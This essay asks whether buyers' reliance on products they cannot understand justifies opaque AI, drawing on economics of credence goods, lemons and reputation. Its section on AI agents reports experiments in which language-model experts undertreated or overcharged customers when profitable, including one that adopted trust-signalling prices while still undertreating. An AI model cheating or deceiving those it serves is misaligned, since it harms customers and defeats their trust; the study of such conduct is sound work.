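# Do consumer markets for products nobody understands justify AI systems whose reasons cannot be inspected?

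## The argument that buyers need not know how a product works

An AI system is opaque when the person relying on it can see its results but cannot inspect or follow how it reached them. Most current AI systems are opaque because they are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting a vast number of internal values to fit examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals, banks, courts and carmakers use AI in high-stakes settings, where one error can cause serious or irreversible harm, such as death, lost liberty or a wrongly refused loan. Critics object to relying on a system in such a setting when nobody can examine its reasons. Defenders often reply that people sensibly buy cameras, cars and medicines without knowing how they work, since finding out would take more effort than it is worth. If that is good enough for a car, which can kill its driver, they argue,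 an AI system should not have to meet a higher standard.

The observation about buyers comes from economics, and one of its fullest statements is Thomas Sowell's *Knowledge and Decisions* (1980). Sowell, an American economist, wrote that no single piece of writing had contributed more to the book's framework than Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945).

### Hayek's tin and Sowell's cameras

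Hayek was writing against central planning. An economy depends on more facts than any one person has, such as which machine is idle or which supplier has surplus stock, and he wanted to explain how people manage to act on them anyway. He used the example of tin, whose price rises if somebody finds a new use for it or a source of supply disappears. Its users then buy less and turn to substitutes, the users of those substitutes adjust in turn, and hardly any of them know which of the two events caused the change. Hayek was most struck by "how little the individual participants need to know" to do the right thing under the price system.

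Sowell extended the point from prices to products. He argued that a civilised person needs to know far less than a member of a primitive community, and does not necessarily know more. His example is an accountant who understands accounting but could not describe the processes that produce his food, his house or his appliances, and who might starve in a jungle beside edible plants. Sowell called civilisation "an enormous device for economizing on knowledge". A few people learn to grow food and a few others learn to make medicines, and because nobody else has to repeat the effort, these specialists can take their subjects much further.

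His favourite illustration was photography. Mathew Brady, who photographed the American Civil War, had to know far more about photographic processes than a later photographer with an automatic camera. Cameras had meanwhile become much harder to make, but a handful of technicians at the factory handled that complexity, and customers got a camera that was easier to use. Similarly, automatic ignition and automatic transmissions made cars harder to build and easier to drive.

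Sowell argued that voters can only choose between processes and hope for good results, whereas "consumers buy results" and leave the process to specialists. A shopper can compare two cameras by looking at the pictures, but a voter comparing two policies on crime has to judge a theory about what causes crime. So a manufacturer with better knowledge will win customers even if none of them have that knowledge. In a later book, *Basic Economics* (fifth edition, 2015), Sowell wrote that a market lets accurate knowledge shape decisions even when 99 percent of the population do not have it.

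People who borrow Sowell's argument tend to leave out parts of it. He said explicitly that somebody has to know how to achieve the result, even if the consumer does not. He also cited the constant complaints and scandals about car and appliance repair as proof of how little owners understand, which makes it harder to argue that their ignorance is harmless. And he thought knowledge was only as good as the process that checks it. A farm boy who claims to know how to milk a cow can be sent to the barn with a pail, and he will come back with milk or without it. A criminologist who claims to understand crime faces no such test. An AI system that predicts which prisoners will reoffend looks more like the criminologist in this respect.

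Hayek's example of the price system gives defenders of opaque AI a stronger argument than Sowell's camera. In his account, nobody designed the price system. People stumbled on it and used it successfully without understanding it, as they use language. So the economists' case does not always depend on an expert who knows how the thing works. But Hayek justified relying on such practices on the ground that they grew out of habits and institutions that had already "proved successful in their own sphere", and an AI model released a few months ago has no such long record of results.

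### The argument in premises

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. People buy and rely on products whose workings they do not understand, including products that can kill them.
2. They are reasonable not to learn, because learning would cost them more than the better decision would be worth.
3. *(Unstated)* Something other than the buyer's understanding keeps the product safe enough to rely on.
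4. An opaque AI system is, for the person or organisation using it, another product of this kind.

Conclusion: it is reasonable to rely on opaque AI systems, in high-stakes settings too, without understanding how they reach their results.

This argument is serious because anyone who relied only on what they personally understood would have to give up air travel and most medicines. Doctors themselves prescribe some drugs that trials have proved effective but nobody can fully explain. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people may need trust exactly where explanation is difficult, whereas most writing on the subject assumes that explanation comes first and trust follows. The paper's reason is that what is obvious to an AI expert can mean nothing to a specialist in another field. Defenders of opaque AI can also cite the philosopher Vincent Müller, who concedes in *Deep opacity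 and AI* (2025) that people's ability to explain themselves is "not too impressive". But they must also account for his point that people demand much more justification from each other as the stakes rise, and write those demands into rules for legal decisions and safety-critical work.

The argument depends on premise 3. Suppose someone is buying brake pads from an unknown seller. Learning metallurgy would take this buyer the same few years whether the pads are sound or will crack on the first hill, so the time required is not evidence of their quality. Premises 1, 2 and 4 would all be true even if the pads were going to crack. A good reason not to study a product is therefore not a reason to rely on it, and a buyer who rationally decides not to learn about brake pads can also rationally refuse to buy them.

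*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI whose reliability varies from task to task, is useful here because it treats the decision to rely separately. A user with a task *x* either uses the AI's output or takes an outside option worth 0. Using the AI is worth

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q

where σ²(x) is the AI's mean squared error on that task and q stands for the stakes. To get q, take the advantage of a correct answer over the outside option and divide it by the loss that each unit of error causes. A low q means that errors are expensive or hard to check. Using the AI pays only if σ²(x) is smaller than q. With an error of 0.5, a user for whom q is 2 gains 0.75, and a user for whom q is 0.25 loses 1, from the same AI doing the same task equally well. The key assumption in the model is that users cannot observe σ²(x) for the task in front of them. They may have seen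 a benchmark score or heard a colleague's story, and neither will reveal whether this particular task sits near a gap in what the AI can do.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) proposes replacing understanding with the trained judgment of the people who deploy the system, along with a minimum of knowledge about what it does. In one example, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and stops the error there. This is a fair example of safety without understanding, but it works because the guard can check the result by looking. The paper goes on to consider the same system inside a weapon that selects and fires at its own targets, where there may be nobody in a position to look.

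### When learning is worth its cost

Premise 2 rests on what economists call rational ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because the effort or expense would outweigh the benefit of a better decision. Anthony Downs introduced the term in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) to explain why voters know so little. One vote almost never changes the outcome, so a voter gains almost nothing by spending an evening on a party's tax plan. The economist James Buchanan made the general point in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Implications of Costly Information*. He argued that because information takes resources to acquire, there is some "optimal" investment in fact-finding at each stage of a decision, and a person who stops there is still choosing rationally.

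For a product that can do harm, the rule is to learn only if the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of learning. Let p₀ be the chance of harm for a buyer who stays ignorant, p₁ the chance for a buyer who has learned, L the size of the harm in money and C the cost of learning. Learning pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Where learning brings a gain instead of preventing a loss, the gain goes on the left-hand side.

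Sowell's example was an amateur photographer who could master shutter speeds and apertures from books but buys a simple Kodak Instamatic instead. Suppose that a photography course costs $1,000 and that the better pictures it leads to are worth $200 to the amateur. Taking the course would mean a loss of $800, so the amateur is right to stay ignorant. A professional who could earn an extra $200 on each of six jobs would make $1,200 from the same course, and would be right to enrol. Whether ignorance is rational depends on the person and their purpose, so it cannot be determined from the product alone.

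Suppose an AI product can do serious damage, and a $1 million inspection would cut each user's chance of suffering a $200,000 harm by 1 in 10,000. The expected saving for each user is $200,000 ÷ 10,000, or $20. No user would pay $1 million for that, as with the photography course, though here the gap between cost and benefit is larger. But a single inspection benefits every user of the product, so it breaks even at 50,000 users and is worth more than it costs beyond that. With 500,000 users, it prevents about 50 harms, worth $10 million, at a cost of $2 per user.

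The greater the potential harm, the fewer users are needed to justify an inspection. If the harm were $2 million, each user would gain $200 from the inspection, and 5,000 users would be enough. If it were $2,000, each would gain 20 cents, and it would take five million. So the same reasoning that excuses each user from inspecting the product also gives users a reason to pay jointly for an inspection, and that reason grows stronger as errors become more harmful. A defender of opaque AI who appeals to rational ignorance should therefore support shared inspection in high-stakes settings.

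Sowell had most of the parts of this argument. He observed that a buyer can compare products whose mechanisms are "wholly unknown to him" by reading the simple results of complex tests in a consumer magazine. He also noted that an organisation with five branches can buy a piece of expertise once, while five separate branches would each pay for it. He would have objected to the idea that the inspector must therefore be a government agency. He argued that officials in such agencies often earn less than people in the industry they oversee and later go to work there, so they are regulating their future employers. The arithmetic doesn't settle who the inspector should be, but it does show that someone has to collect the money, because once the findings are public each user would rather read them for free and let the others pay.

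This calculation depends on all users having the same product and on somebody being able to estimate the loss at stake. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, sometimes before anybody could finish reviewing the previous version. If the $20 covers a year's use and four versions in that year each need a new $1 million inspection, the break-even point rises from 50,000 users to 200,000. A buyer of a cheap camera knows that not understanding it can, at worst, spoil the holiday pictures. But the user of an opaque system may have no idea whether the avoidable risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50, and the rule cannot be applied without some such estimate.

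*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, found behaviour that fits the rule up to a point. Participants accepted low-stakes outputs more readily, and under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the output. Some of this was deliberate delegation. But many of the remaining checks were easy ones: whether the agent had finished, whether the output looked plausible, and whether the application ran. One participant became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another thought that people who did without AI tools would fall behind those who used them, which adds a disadvantage to learning that the camera buyer never faces. A third reported that coding skills were "getting rusty", which matters for the rule because people who leave the work to an AI will find it harder to check the AI later.

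### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Buyers can fail to understand a product for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Wood and Rebera, following a 2016 analysis by Jenna Burrell, point out that the obstacle can lie in the user as well as in the system. It may be secrecy, a lack of expertise, or a system too complex for anyone to understand.

When a system is kept secret, somebody knows how it works and will not tell. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Frank Pasquale's work on financial and search algorithms, which operators chose to conceal although outsiders could have understood them. In one of Müller's examples, a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided", even though it could find out why. The remedy is to disclose how the system works, if necessary only to an inspector who keeps the information confidential.

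A person who lacks expertise cannot use the information even though it is available. Camera buyers are normally in this position. Training would solve the problem, as would hiring someone already trained, which is usually cheaper.

A different obstacle arises when a system is too complex for anyone to understand. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes statistical inference across so many dimensions that even experts often cannot follow it. Disclosure does not help much here, because an expert who can see every internal value of a neural network may still be unable to say why it refused a loan. Wood and Rebera separate systems that are opaque in practice, because there is too much to examine in the time available, from systems that are opaque in principle, which no human is in a position to understand. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are both. It is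 hard to dispute that these systems are opaque in practice. Part of their reason for calling them opaque in principle is that such systems form some of their own programming without a person overseeing it. This reason seems too weak, since nobody designed the human heart and physiologists understand it fairly well. Müller keeps the term "deep opacity" for cases where even an expert's best efforts could not remove the obstacle. He distinguishes these from the usual black box, which experts also cannot understand but might come to understand through research.

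A single system can be opaque in all three ways. A hospital manager lacks the training to assess a diagnostic tool. A consultant the manager hires has the training, but the vendor's confidentiality terms prevent the consultant from inspecting the tool. The vendor's engineers can inspect the whole system but still cannot say which features of a scan produced the diagnosis.

The comparison with cameras is incomplete because cameras are opaque to their buyers only through secrecy and lack of expertise, whereas nobody understands some parts of how a neural network works. Sowell repeated the old observation that no single person knows how to make a pencil, since nobody can mine the graphite, grow the wood, produce the rubber and run the business as well. A defender might argue that if such scattered knowledge is good enough for pencils, perhaps it is good enough for AI. But somebody understands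 each part of making a pencil, so a customer with a broken one could in principle trace the fault to the person who understands the faulty part. The $1 million inspector can open what a company has kept secret, but where complexity is the obstacle, the inspector may be able to do little more than watch what the system does.

### Users and decision subjects

So far, the person who does not know how the product works has also been the person who bears the risk. Someone who buys a camera chooses it and gets the blurred pictures, and someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is in the same position. In lending, justice and much of medicine, the roles are split between the user, who is the person or organisation that buys or operates the AI system, and the decision subject, who is the person the system helps to make a decision about. The decision subject often had no part in choosing the system.

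Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, make this point central to their account of public trust. They argue that members of the public are subject to AI more than they are users of it, and do not choose it as they would a gadget in a shop. Public distrust therefore does not reach developers as lost sales, the signal on which Sowell's market depends. Yet Knowles and Richards agree with the defender of opaque AI that the public does not need to know how AI works. They think the public needs to know that someone with the skill to examine these systems does so and has the authority to act on what they find. The defender's argument leaves this premise unstated, and they complain that nobody has yet made it true for AI.

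Rational ignorance works less well when one party pays for information and another benefits from it. Suppose that explaining a refusal would cost a bank $50 and save it $5 in complaints, while an applicant with a mistake in the file would gain $2,000 from learning of it. The bank applies the rule correctly to its own costs and benefits and stays ignorant, but it leaves out the applicant's $2,000. Inspection has the same problem. If the $200,000 harm falls on people outside the bank, the bank may see no benefit to itself from inspecting, however many customers it has.

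The decision subject may also want reasons, which a camera buyer does not need. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare the answer "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" to a parent's "Because I said so". Both give a reason of a sort, but neither helps the listener understand or act. They hold that an explanation should leave its hearer able to act in a more informed way, which for a refused applicant could mean correcting a record or paying off a debt before applying again. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that people are more willing to accept decisions that go against them when the authority gives reasons they can follow. An accurate system could still leave a decision subject unable to act on a decision and less willing to accept it.

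Whether the argument succeeds for AI depends on how well its unstated premise holds up. The things that might make the premise true are results the buyer can see, the seller's reputation, clinical trials, testing, makers who understand what they sell, the freedom to choose something else, liability for harm, and inspection by independent specialists.

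## When buyers can judge a product by its results

Sowell's amateur photographer doesn't need to understand optics because the pictures show whether the camera works. Users can judge many AI products the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem can read the poem, and a programmer who asks for a button that changes colour can click it. But this only protects users who can tell a good result from a bad one. Economists have classified products by whether, and when, a buyer can do that.

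### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can assess before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can assess only by using them. A coat is a search good because a shopper can try it on. Wine is an experience good because the buyer has to open the bottle to taste it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are a typical example. If a car starts again after a $900 repair, its owner can tell that it starts but not whether a $50 part would have done just as well. The mechanic does know, and economists call this difference in knowledge an information asymmetry.

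Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, 2011). In the first, buyers notice the benefit but don't know what they needed, as with the car. In the second, they never find out what they got. For example, a shopper can eat a tin of tuna without learning whether the boat that caught it was safe for dolphins.

Repeat purchase protects a café's customers very well. Anybody who gets a bad coffee notices at the first sip, knows that the coffee is to blame, and can go somewhere else tomorrow. Repeat purchase protects buyers less well when the result is hard to see, arrives late or has several possible causes. In *Consumer Search and Public Policy*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Beales, Mazis and colleagues (1980) concluded that personal experience works best for cheap, frequently bought products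 with no hidden health or safety risks. They gave home insulation as an example of a product that is hard to judge by experience. Weather and fuel prices change from year to year, so a lower heating bill is weak evidence that the insulation works. A family that moved in after the insulation was installed has no earlier bill to compare. And if the house is cold, the installer may be at fault rather than the material.

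The same paper gives some support to Sowell's argument. Beales and colleagues noted that sellers will compete on a quality that only a minority of buyers can recognise, if that minority makes up enough of the market, and that the other buyers then benefit too. But sellers also respond to the shortcuts those other buyers use. If shoppers judge the freshness of bread by how soft it is, a baker can add chemicals that keep old bread soft. Similarly, if people judge a chatbot's tax advice by how clear and confident it sounds, the developer has a reason to make it sound clearer and more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

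### Where AI products fall

The same AI product can be a search good for one person and a credence good for another. A bilingual lawyer who asks for a translation of a contract can compare it with the original before anybody signs. Her client, who reads only one of the two languages, can't tell from a fluent translation whether the system dropped a "not" from clause 12. The client may discover the error years later in a dispute, or may never discover it.

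Even attentive users have little evidence for judging whether tax advice is right. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a freelancer that she can deduct her rent. Nothing happens unless the tax office checks her return, so the wrong answer can look right for a long time. If the chatbot instead wrongly tells her that she can't deduct an expense, she may pay too much and never find out.

After a diagnosis, patients see whether they recover, but they can't easily tell why. Many infections clear up by themselves, so a patient who took an unnecessary antibiotic gets better and credits the antibiotic. Other patients get worse despite the right treatment. Diagnosis is the first kind of credence good, where the patient feels the outcome without knowing what the illness required.

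Loan refusals are even harder to judge by their results. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a bank, which lends to the 700 its AI system recommends, and 35 of those default. The bank can see that 5% of its borrowers defaulted, but not what the other 300 applicants would have done. If 240 of them would have defaulted, the system is very good, but if 240 would have repaid, it has turned away many good customers. The bank's records would be the same in either case, because it has repayment data only for the loans it made. The refused applicants know even less, since each of them sees only one refusal.

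Defenders of opaque AI can reasonably reply that organisations see far more results than individuals do. A hospital can compare thousands of AI diagnoses with later biopsies. The bank could lend to a random 50 of the 300, and if 40 of them repaid, it would have good evidence that the system was refusing the wrong people. That experiment would cost it ten bad loans. So an AI system can become an experience good for its user if the user is willing to pay for such tests.

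### A market for treatments that customers cannot check

Economists have a standard model of what happens when nobody pays to find out. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a version in which four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both kinds. The experts post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers, and each customer either picks an expert or stays away and keeps 1.6. Customers who pick an expert have to accept the treatment and the bill. The expert can diagnose the problem perfectly and at no cost.

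An expert can cheat in three ways: give the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), give the expensive treatment for a small one (overtreatment), or give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). An AI company that charged for its best model but secretly answered with a cheaper one would overcharge on easy questions and undertreat on hard ones.

If there are no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and always charges the higher price, *p*. Customers expect this. They know that the cheap treatment will work half the time, so the expected gain from seeing an expert is

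½ × 10 − p = 5 − p.

This beats 1.6 only if *p* is 3 or less. Since the cheap treatment costs 2, competition pushes the price down to 3, where the expert makes 1 and the customer makes 2 on average. Each pair earns 3, so the four pairs earn 12 in total.

Suppose customers can verify which treatment they got, but not whether they needed it. Experts can no longer overcharge, but they will still favour whichever treatment leaves them the larger profit. They can win customers by removing that temptation, charging 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. The expert then makes 1 either way and, by assumption, is honest when there is nothing to gain from cheating. The customer pays 5 on average to fix a problem worth 10, and so gains 5. An expert who always gave the expensive treatment at 7 would leave the customer only 3, and one who always gave the cheap treatment at 3 would leave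 only 2, so both would lose their customers to the honest expert. Each pair of expert and customer now gains 6, for a market total of 24.

Liability produces the same total in a different way. If experts have to solve the problem, they use the cheap treatment for small problems and the expensive one for big problems, at an average cost of 4. They still charge everybody the higher price, but competition brings that price down to 5. The expert makes 1 on average and the customer gains 5, so the four pairs earn 24.

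The missing 12 comes entirely from undertreatment. On average, two of the four customers have big problems, and each loses a solution worth 10 that would have cost only 4 more to provide. Overcharging only moves money from the customer to the expert. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, worked out when competition alone makes experts honest. Customers must be alike, having one expert both diagnose and treat must be much cheaper than using two, and either verifiability or liability must hold. Without verifiability or liability, customers with big problems go untreated however much experts compete.

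### What people did in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model with 936 students, who played for real money in groups of four sellers and four buyers over 16 rounds. They ran 16 versions, one for each combination of liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. Both sellers and buyers earned 1.6 for not trading. In the versions without competition, each buyer met one random seller per round and could only accept or reject that seller's prices.

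With no rules and no competition, sellers undertreated 53% of the big problems and overcharged 88% of the buyers with small ones. The market achieved 18% of the possible gains from trade. Liability raised that share to 84%. With verifiability, sellers undertreated 60% of the big problems and the market achieved 16% of the possible gains, although verifiability should have worked as well as liability.

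Verifiability failed because of the prices sellers chose. They most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which looks fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 4 from a small problem and 2 from a big one. But the seller's profit is then twice as high on the cheap treatment, which gives sellers a reason to undertreat. Only about 4% of price lists had the equal profits on both treatments that the theory relies on.

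Buyers reacted to bad results. They traded 57% of the time in the round after a successful treatment and 32% after an undertreatment. But a buyer with a small problem got a successful treatment even from the worst seller, and so learned nothing about that seller's honesty. Buyers therefore learned slowly, and in the versions without liability or competition they earned less on average than they would have by not trading.

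When buyers could choose between four sellers, prices fell by about 2 and more people traded, but without rules the market still achieved only 13% of the possible gains. That share rose to 34% with verifiability and 92% with liability. With neither rules nor competition, about a quarter of sellers still gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds reduced overcharging in that setting from 88% to 62%, but did not reduce undertreatment. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

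### Dentists, taxis and garages

*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) tested whether dentists recommend unnecessary treatment, since students in a laboratory might cheat more readily than professionals with real patients. The same patient, who needed no treatment, visited 180 dentists in Switzerland. He had a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity, for which Swiss guidelines recommend brushing and a check-up in a year. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, 50 of the dentists recommended treatment, at an average quote of about $550.

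Some of those 50 may have honestly disagreed with the guidelines. But the recommendations varied with factors unrelated to the tooth. They were more common among dentists who could offer an early appointment, a sign that they had time to fill. A later version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* also reports that in standard visits dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often when the patient appeared to have a higher social status.

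Taxi passengers have the same difficulty in an unfamiliar city. *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers in Athens took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours. Passengers who seemed not to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. In a second experiment, by Sutter and two co-authors, passengers who mentioned that their employer would reimburse them were about 13% more likely to pay too much. Drivers apparently expected that passengers spending someone else's money would not argue. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system is often in a similar position, since other people suffer much of the harm from the system's errors.

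Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite older evidence on repairs, a survey for the US Department of Transportation which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That comparison is weaker evidence than the dental experiment, because doctors' families may be healthier, but it fits the pattern of experts treating informed customers differently.

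Going back to the same expert may not protect buyers from fraud either. In *Doing Less for More*, Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) model a dishonest mechanic who deliberately starts with a cheap repair that won't work. The customer accepts because it is cheap. When the car breaks down again, returning to the same garage is less trouble than finding a new one, so the mechanic sells the expensive repair as well. This result is theoretical, but it shows that repeat business can reward fraud when it is hard to find another garage.

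These findings partly support defenders of opaque AI. If more than a quarter of dentists would drill a tooth that needs only brushing, an AI system could be an improvement without being perfect, and a patient might well use one to check what the dentist said. But defenders would need evidence that the AI system makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than the dentist. They can no longer argue that people manage well without understanding what they buy, because people in these markets do rather badly.

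### AI agents as experts and customers

AI agents could in principle do better than people in such a market, because they can follow the arithmetic and, as customers, might spot a price list that rewards undertreatment. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this by having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet play all eight roles in a single round, with 40 simulated markets for each combination of rule and objective. Without liability, no AI customer approached an expert in any market, because experts set their prices too high and customers expected them to cheat. The customers were often right. Experts with no stated objective cheated much of the time, and those told to maximise their own income cheated whenever it was profitable. Under liability, every customer took part.

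Erlei then had human customers deal with the AI experts. Without rules, 44% to 50% of customers approached an AI expert, compared with 66% for human experts. Customers in a group of four together earned about 4.5 less with AI experts than with human ones, and the experts earned about 1.2 more. Liability removed the difference in trust, and roughly 77% of customers approached the expert whether it was human or AI.

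One variant especially weakens the case for applying the habits of consumer markets to AI. Erlei gave the AI expert 300 examples of how human customers had responded to prices. When treatment was verifiable, the AI then charged 4 and 8. These prices earn the expert the same profit on either treatment, and people trust them as a sign of honesty, which they usually are. Customers approached the AI as often as they approached human experts, but it still undertreated them.

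Erlei and Meub repeated the AI-only markets with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In a single round without rules, AI customers again avoided all experts except those instructed to maximise the two sides' combined income. Under liability, all the customers took part. With verifiable treatment, their choices made little sense by the standard theory. They avoided experts who charged 5 and 9, prices that leave nothing to gain by cheating, and strongly favoured experts who charged 4 and 7, prices that make undertreatment more profitable.

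Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all the customers entered the market, though they did so mostly because prices were low. The table shows the results when four experts competed and could not build reputations. Erlei and Meub took the human figures from Dulleck and colleagues.

| Experts | Customers who traded, no rules | Big problems undertreated, no rules | Customers who traded, verifiable treatment | Big problems undertreated, verifiable treatment |
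|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 73% | 88% | 53% |
| AI, no stated objective | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| AI, maximise own income | 67% | 100% | 89% | 97% |
| AI, care only about fairness | 100% | 2% | 94% | 0% |
| AI, maximise combined income | 100% | 6% | 100% | 3% |

The AI experts' behaviour depended almost entirely on one sentence of instructions, whereas the human sellers were a mixture of honest and dishonest people. The AI experts that maximised combined income were too generous to stay in business. Where there were no rules, they lost about $60 per group over the 16 rounds.

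The effect of reputation is harder to determine. With selfish experts and no rules, customers who could recognise an expert from earlier rounds earned $55 per group over the 16 rounds, while customers who could not earned $160. A group that never traded would have earned $102. Most of the gap between the two versions must come from how many customers happened to have small problems, rather than from reputation, because the experts undertreated every big problem in both versions and charged nearly the same prices (4.11 on average with reputation and 3.95 without). Working backwards from the reported earnings, small problems made up about 48% of the cases treated with reputation and 69% without it.

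Reputation seemed to help when the experts had no stated objective. Customers' earnings rose from $103 to $184, though part of that rise also looks like luck with the mix of problems. Undertreatment is a better measure of the effect than earnings, and it fell only from nearly 100% to 87%. The AI customers could see which experts had left them with an unsolved problem, but they kept going back to those experts if the price was low enough.

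These percentages don't predict how often AI products will cheat their customers. Even among people, the rates depend heavily on the set-up. Erlei recruited his human experts online for single rounds, and only 15% to 20% of them overcharged their customers, compared with 88% of the students in the harshest version of the earlier experiment. The AI agents were prompted to act as participants in an experiment, and all the agents in a market ran on the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models, which might behave differently. The liability rule also made it impossible for experts to leave a problem unsolved, which no court can guarantee.

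A more basic limitation is that every expert in these markets made a perfect diagnosis, so the AI experts undertreated people only because it was profitable. With an opaque diagnostic system, honest mistakes that nobody notices are at least as worrying as fraud, and these markets cannot show how common such mistakes would be or whether customers would catch them.

### Publishing the AI expert's objective

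Erlei's last experiment tried a remedy that is not available with human experts, because nobody can put their motives on a label. Human experts could let Claude set their prices and choose their treatments, and a large majority did. In some versions they could also choose Claude's objective. Many had it maximise their own income, but slightly more than half chose an objective that also took the customer into account.

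Those good intentions achieved very little when customers could not see the objective. Once they could see it, the proportion who approached an expert rose from 66% to 80% in the market without rules, and the market's income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. The share of customers who chose an AI expert with a selfish objective fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who chose one that maximised combined income rose from 20% to 58%. Erlei puts the gain from disclosure at roughly 20 percentage points, compared with about 35 from liability. Customers benefited from disclosure without needing to understand how Claude worked, which supports the case for opaque AI.

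However, customers could trust the label because the experimenter had supplied it. In the market without rules, experts earned most by using a selfish AI and not disclosing it. Erlei points out that without some way to enforce honesty, every expert would claim to serve the customer's interests, and the label would be worthless.

Customers could not reliably predict what an AI expert would do even from a truthful label. In Erlei's AI-only markets with verifiable treatment, the experts that were supposed to care only about fairness still undertreated about half of the big problems. Under liability, those supposed to maximise combined income overcharged their customers 92% of the time. They were following their instructions, since overcharging moves money from the customer to the expert without changing the total, but a customer who chose them for their kind-sounding objective would probably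 have expected an honest bill.

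## Reputation and disclosure when sellers know more than buyers

When customers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they will not pay extra for quality, which can drive honest sellers out of business. The economist George Akerlof explained how in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) ("lemon" is American slang for a bad used car).

### A market that good sellers leave

Suppose used cars come in four equally common grades, worth $12,000, $9,000, $6,000 and $3,000 to a buyer. Each owner knows their own car's grade and will accept 80% of what it is worth to a buyer. Buyers know only the mix of grades, so they will pay at most the average value, $7,500. The owners of the best cars want $9,600, so they keep them. The remaining cars are worth $6,000 on average, so owners of the second grade, who want $7,200, keep theirs too. The average then falls to $4,500, and owners of the third grade, who want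 $4,800, also leave the market. Only the $3,000 cars are still for sale, even though every car was worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

These buyers soon find out what they bought, unlike customers in a market for credence goods, but they lose because they find out after paying.

The same could happen to AI systems. A developer that tests a diagnostic tool on patients from twenty hospitals spends more than one that uses patients from a single hospital. If customers cannot tell the two tools apart, they will pay the same for both, and the careful developer may never recover the cost of the extra testing.

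A defender of opaque AI would point out that plenty of good used cars are sold. Akerlof himself discussed guarantees, licences and brand names as ways to keep such markets going. Brand names especially help the defender's case, because a buyer can rely on a seller's reputation without learning anything about the product.

### When a reputation is worth protecting

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when reputation is enough in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A seller stays honest if the future profit it would lose by cheating is worth more than the gain from cheating. In the simplest case, customers discover the cheating within a year and never come back, so honesty pays when

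π/r > G,

where π is the yearly profit from honest sales, r is the interest rate and G is the one-time gain from cheating. Dividing by r converts an endless series of yearly profits, starting next year, into its value today. A seller with an honest profit of $1 million a year and an interest rate of 10% has $10 million to lose, so it would not cheat to gain $3 million.

The condition fails if competition has eliminated the profit on honest sales. Klein and Leffler concluded that customers have to pay somewhat more than a good product costs to make, because the seller then stands to lose that premium by cheating. This may help explain why Mimra and colleagues found more fraud where sellers competed on price.

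Slow detection also makes the condition harder to meet. If customers take four years to notice, the seller can collect the $3 million four times. In present value, it gains about $10.5 million and loses about $7.5 million in later profits, so cheating is profitable.

AI customers could easily be that slow to notice a drop in quality. Suppose a developer cuts corners and its system's error rate rises from 1% to 2%. A clinic that checks 50 results a month will see about one extra error every two months, which looks like bad luck. If the developer releases a new version every three months, the clinic has to start counting again each time. Customers could still punish the developer for a bad version, since its name stays the same, but only if they noticed the version was bad.

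A seller that may soon leave the market has less to lose. If its chance of leaving each year is h, its future profits are worth π(1 − h)/(r + h). If h is 20%, the $10 million falls to about $2.7 million, so the seller does better by taking the $3 million.

Large AI developers have good reason not to cheat their customers, because a company that expects billions of dollars in future profits would be foolish to risk them for a few million. But concern for reputation deters only the kinds of cheating that customers might discover.

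### Charges for hidden text

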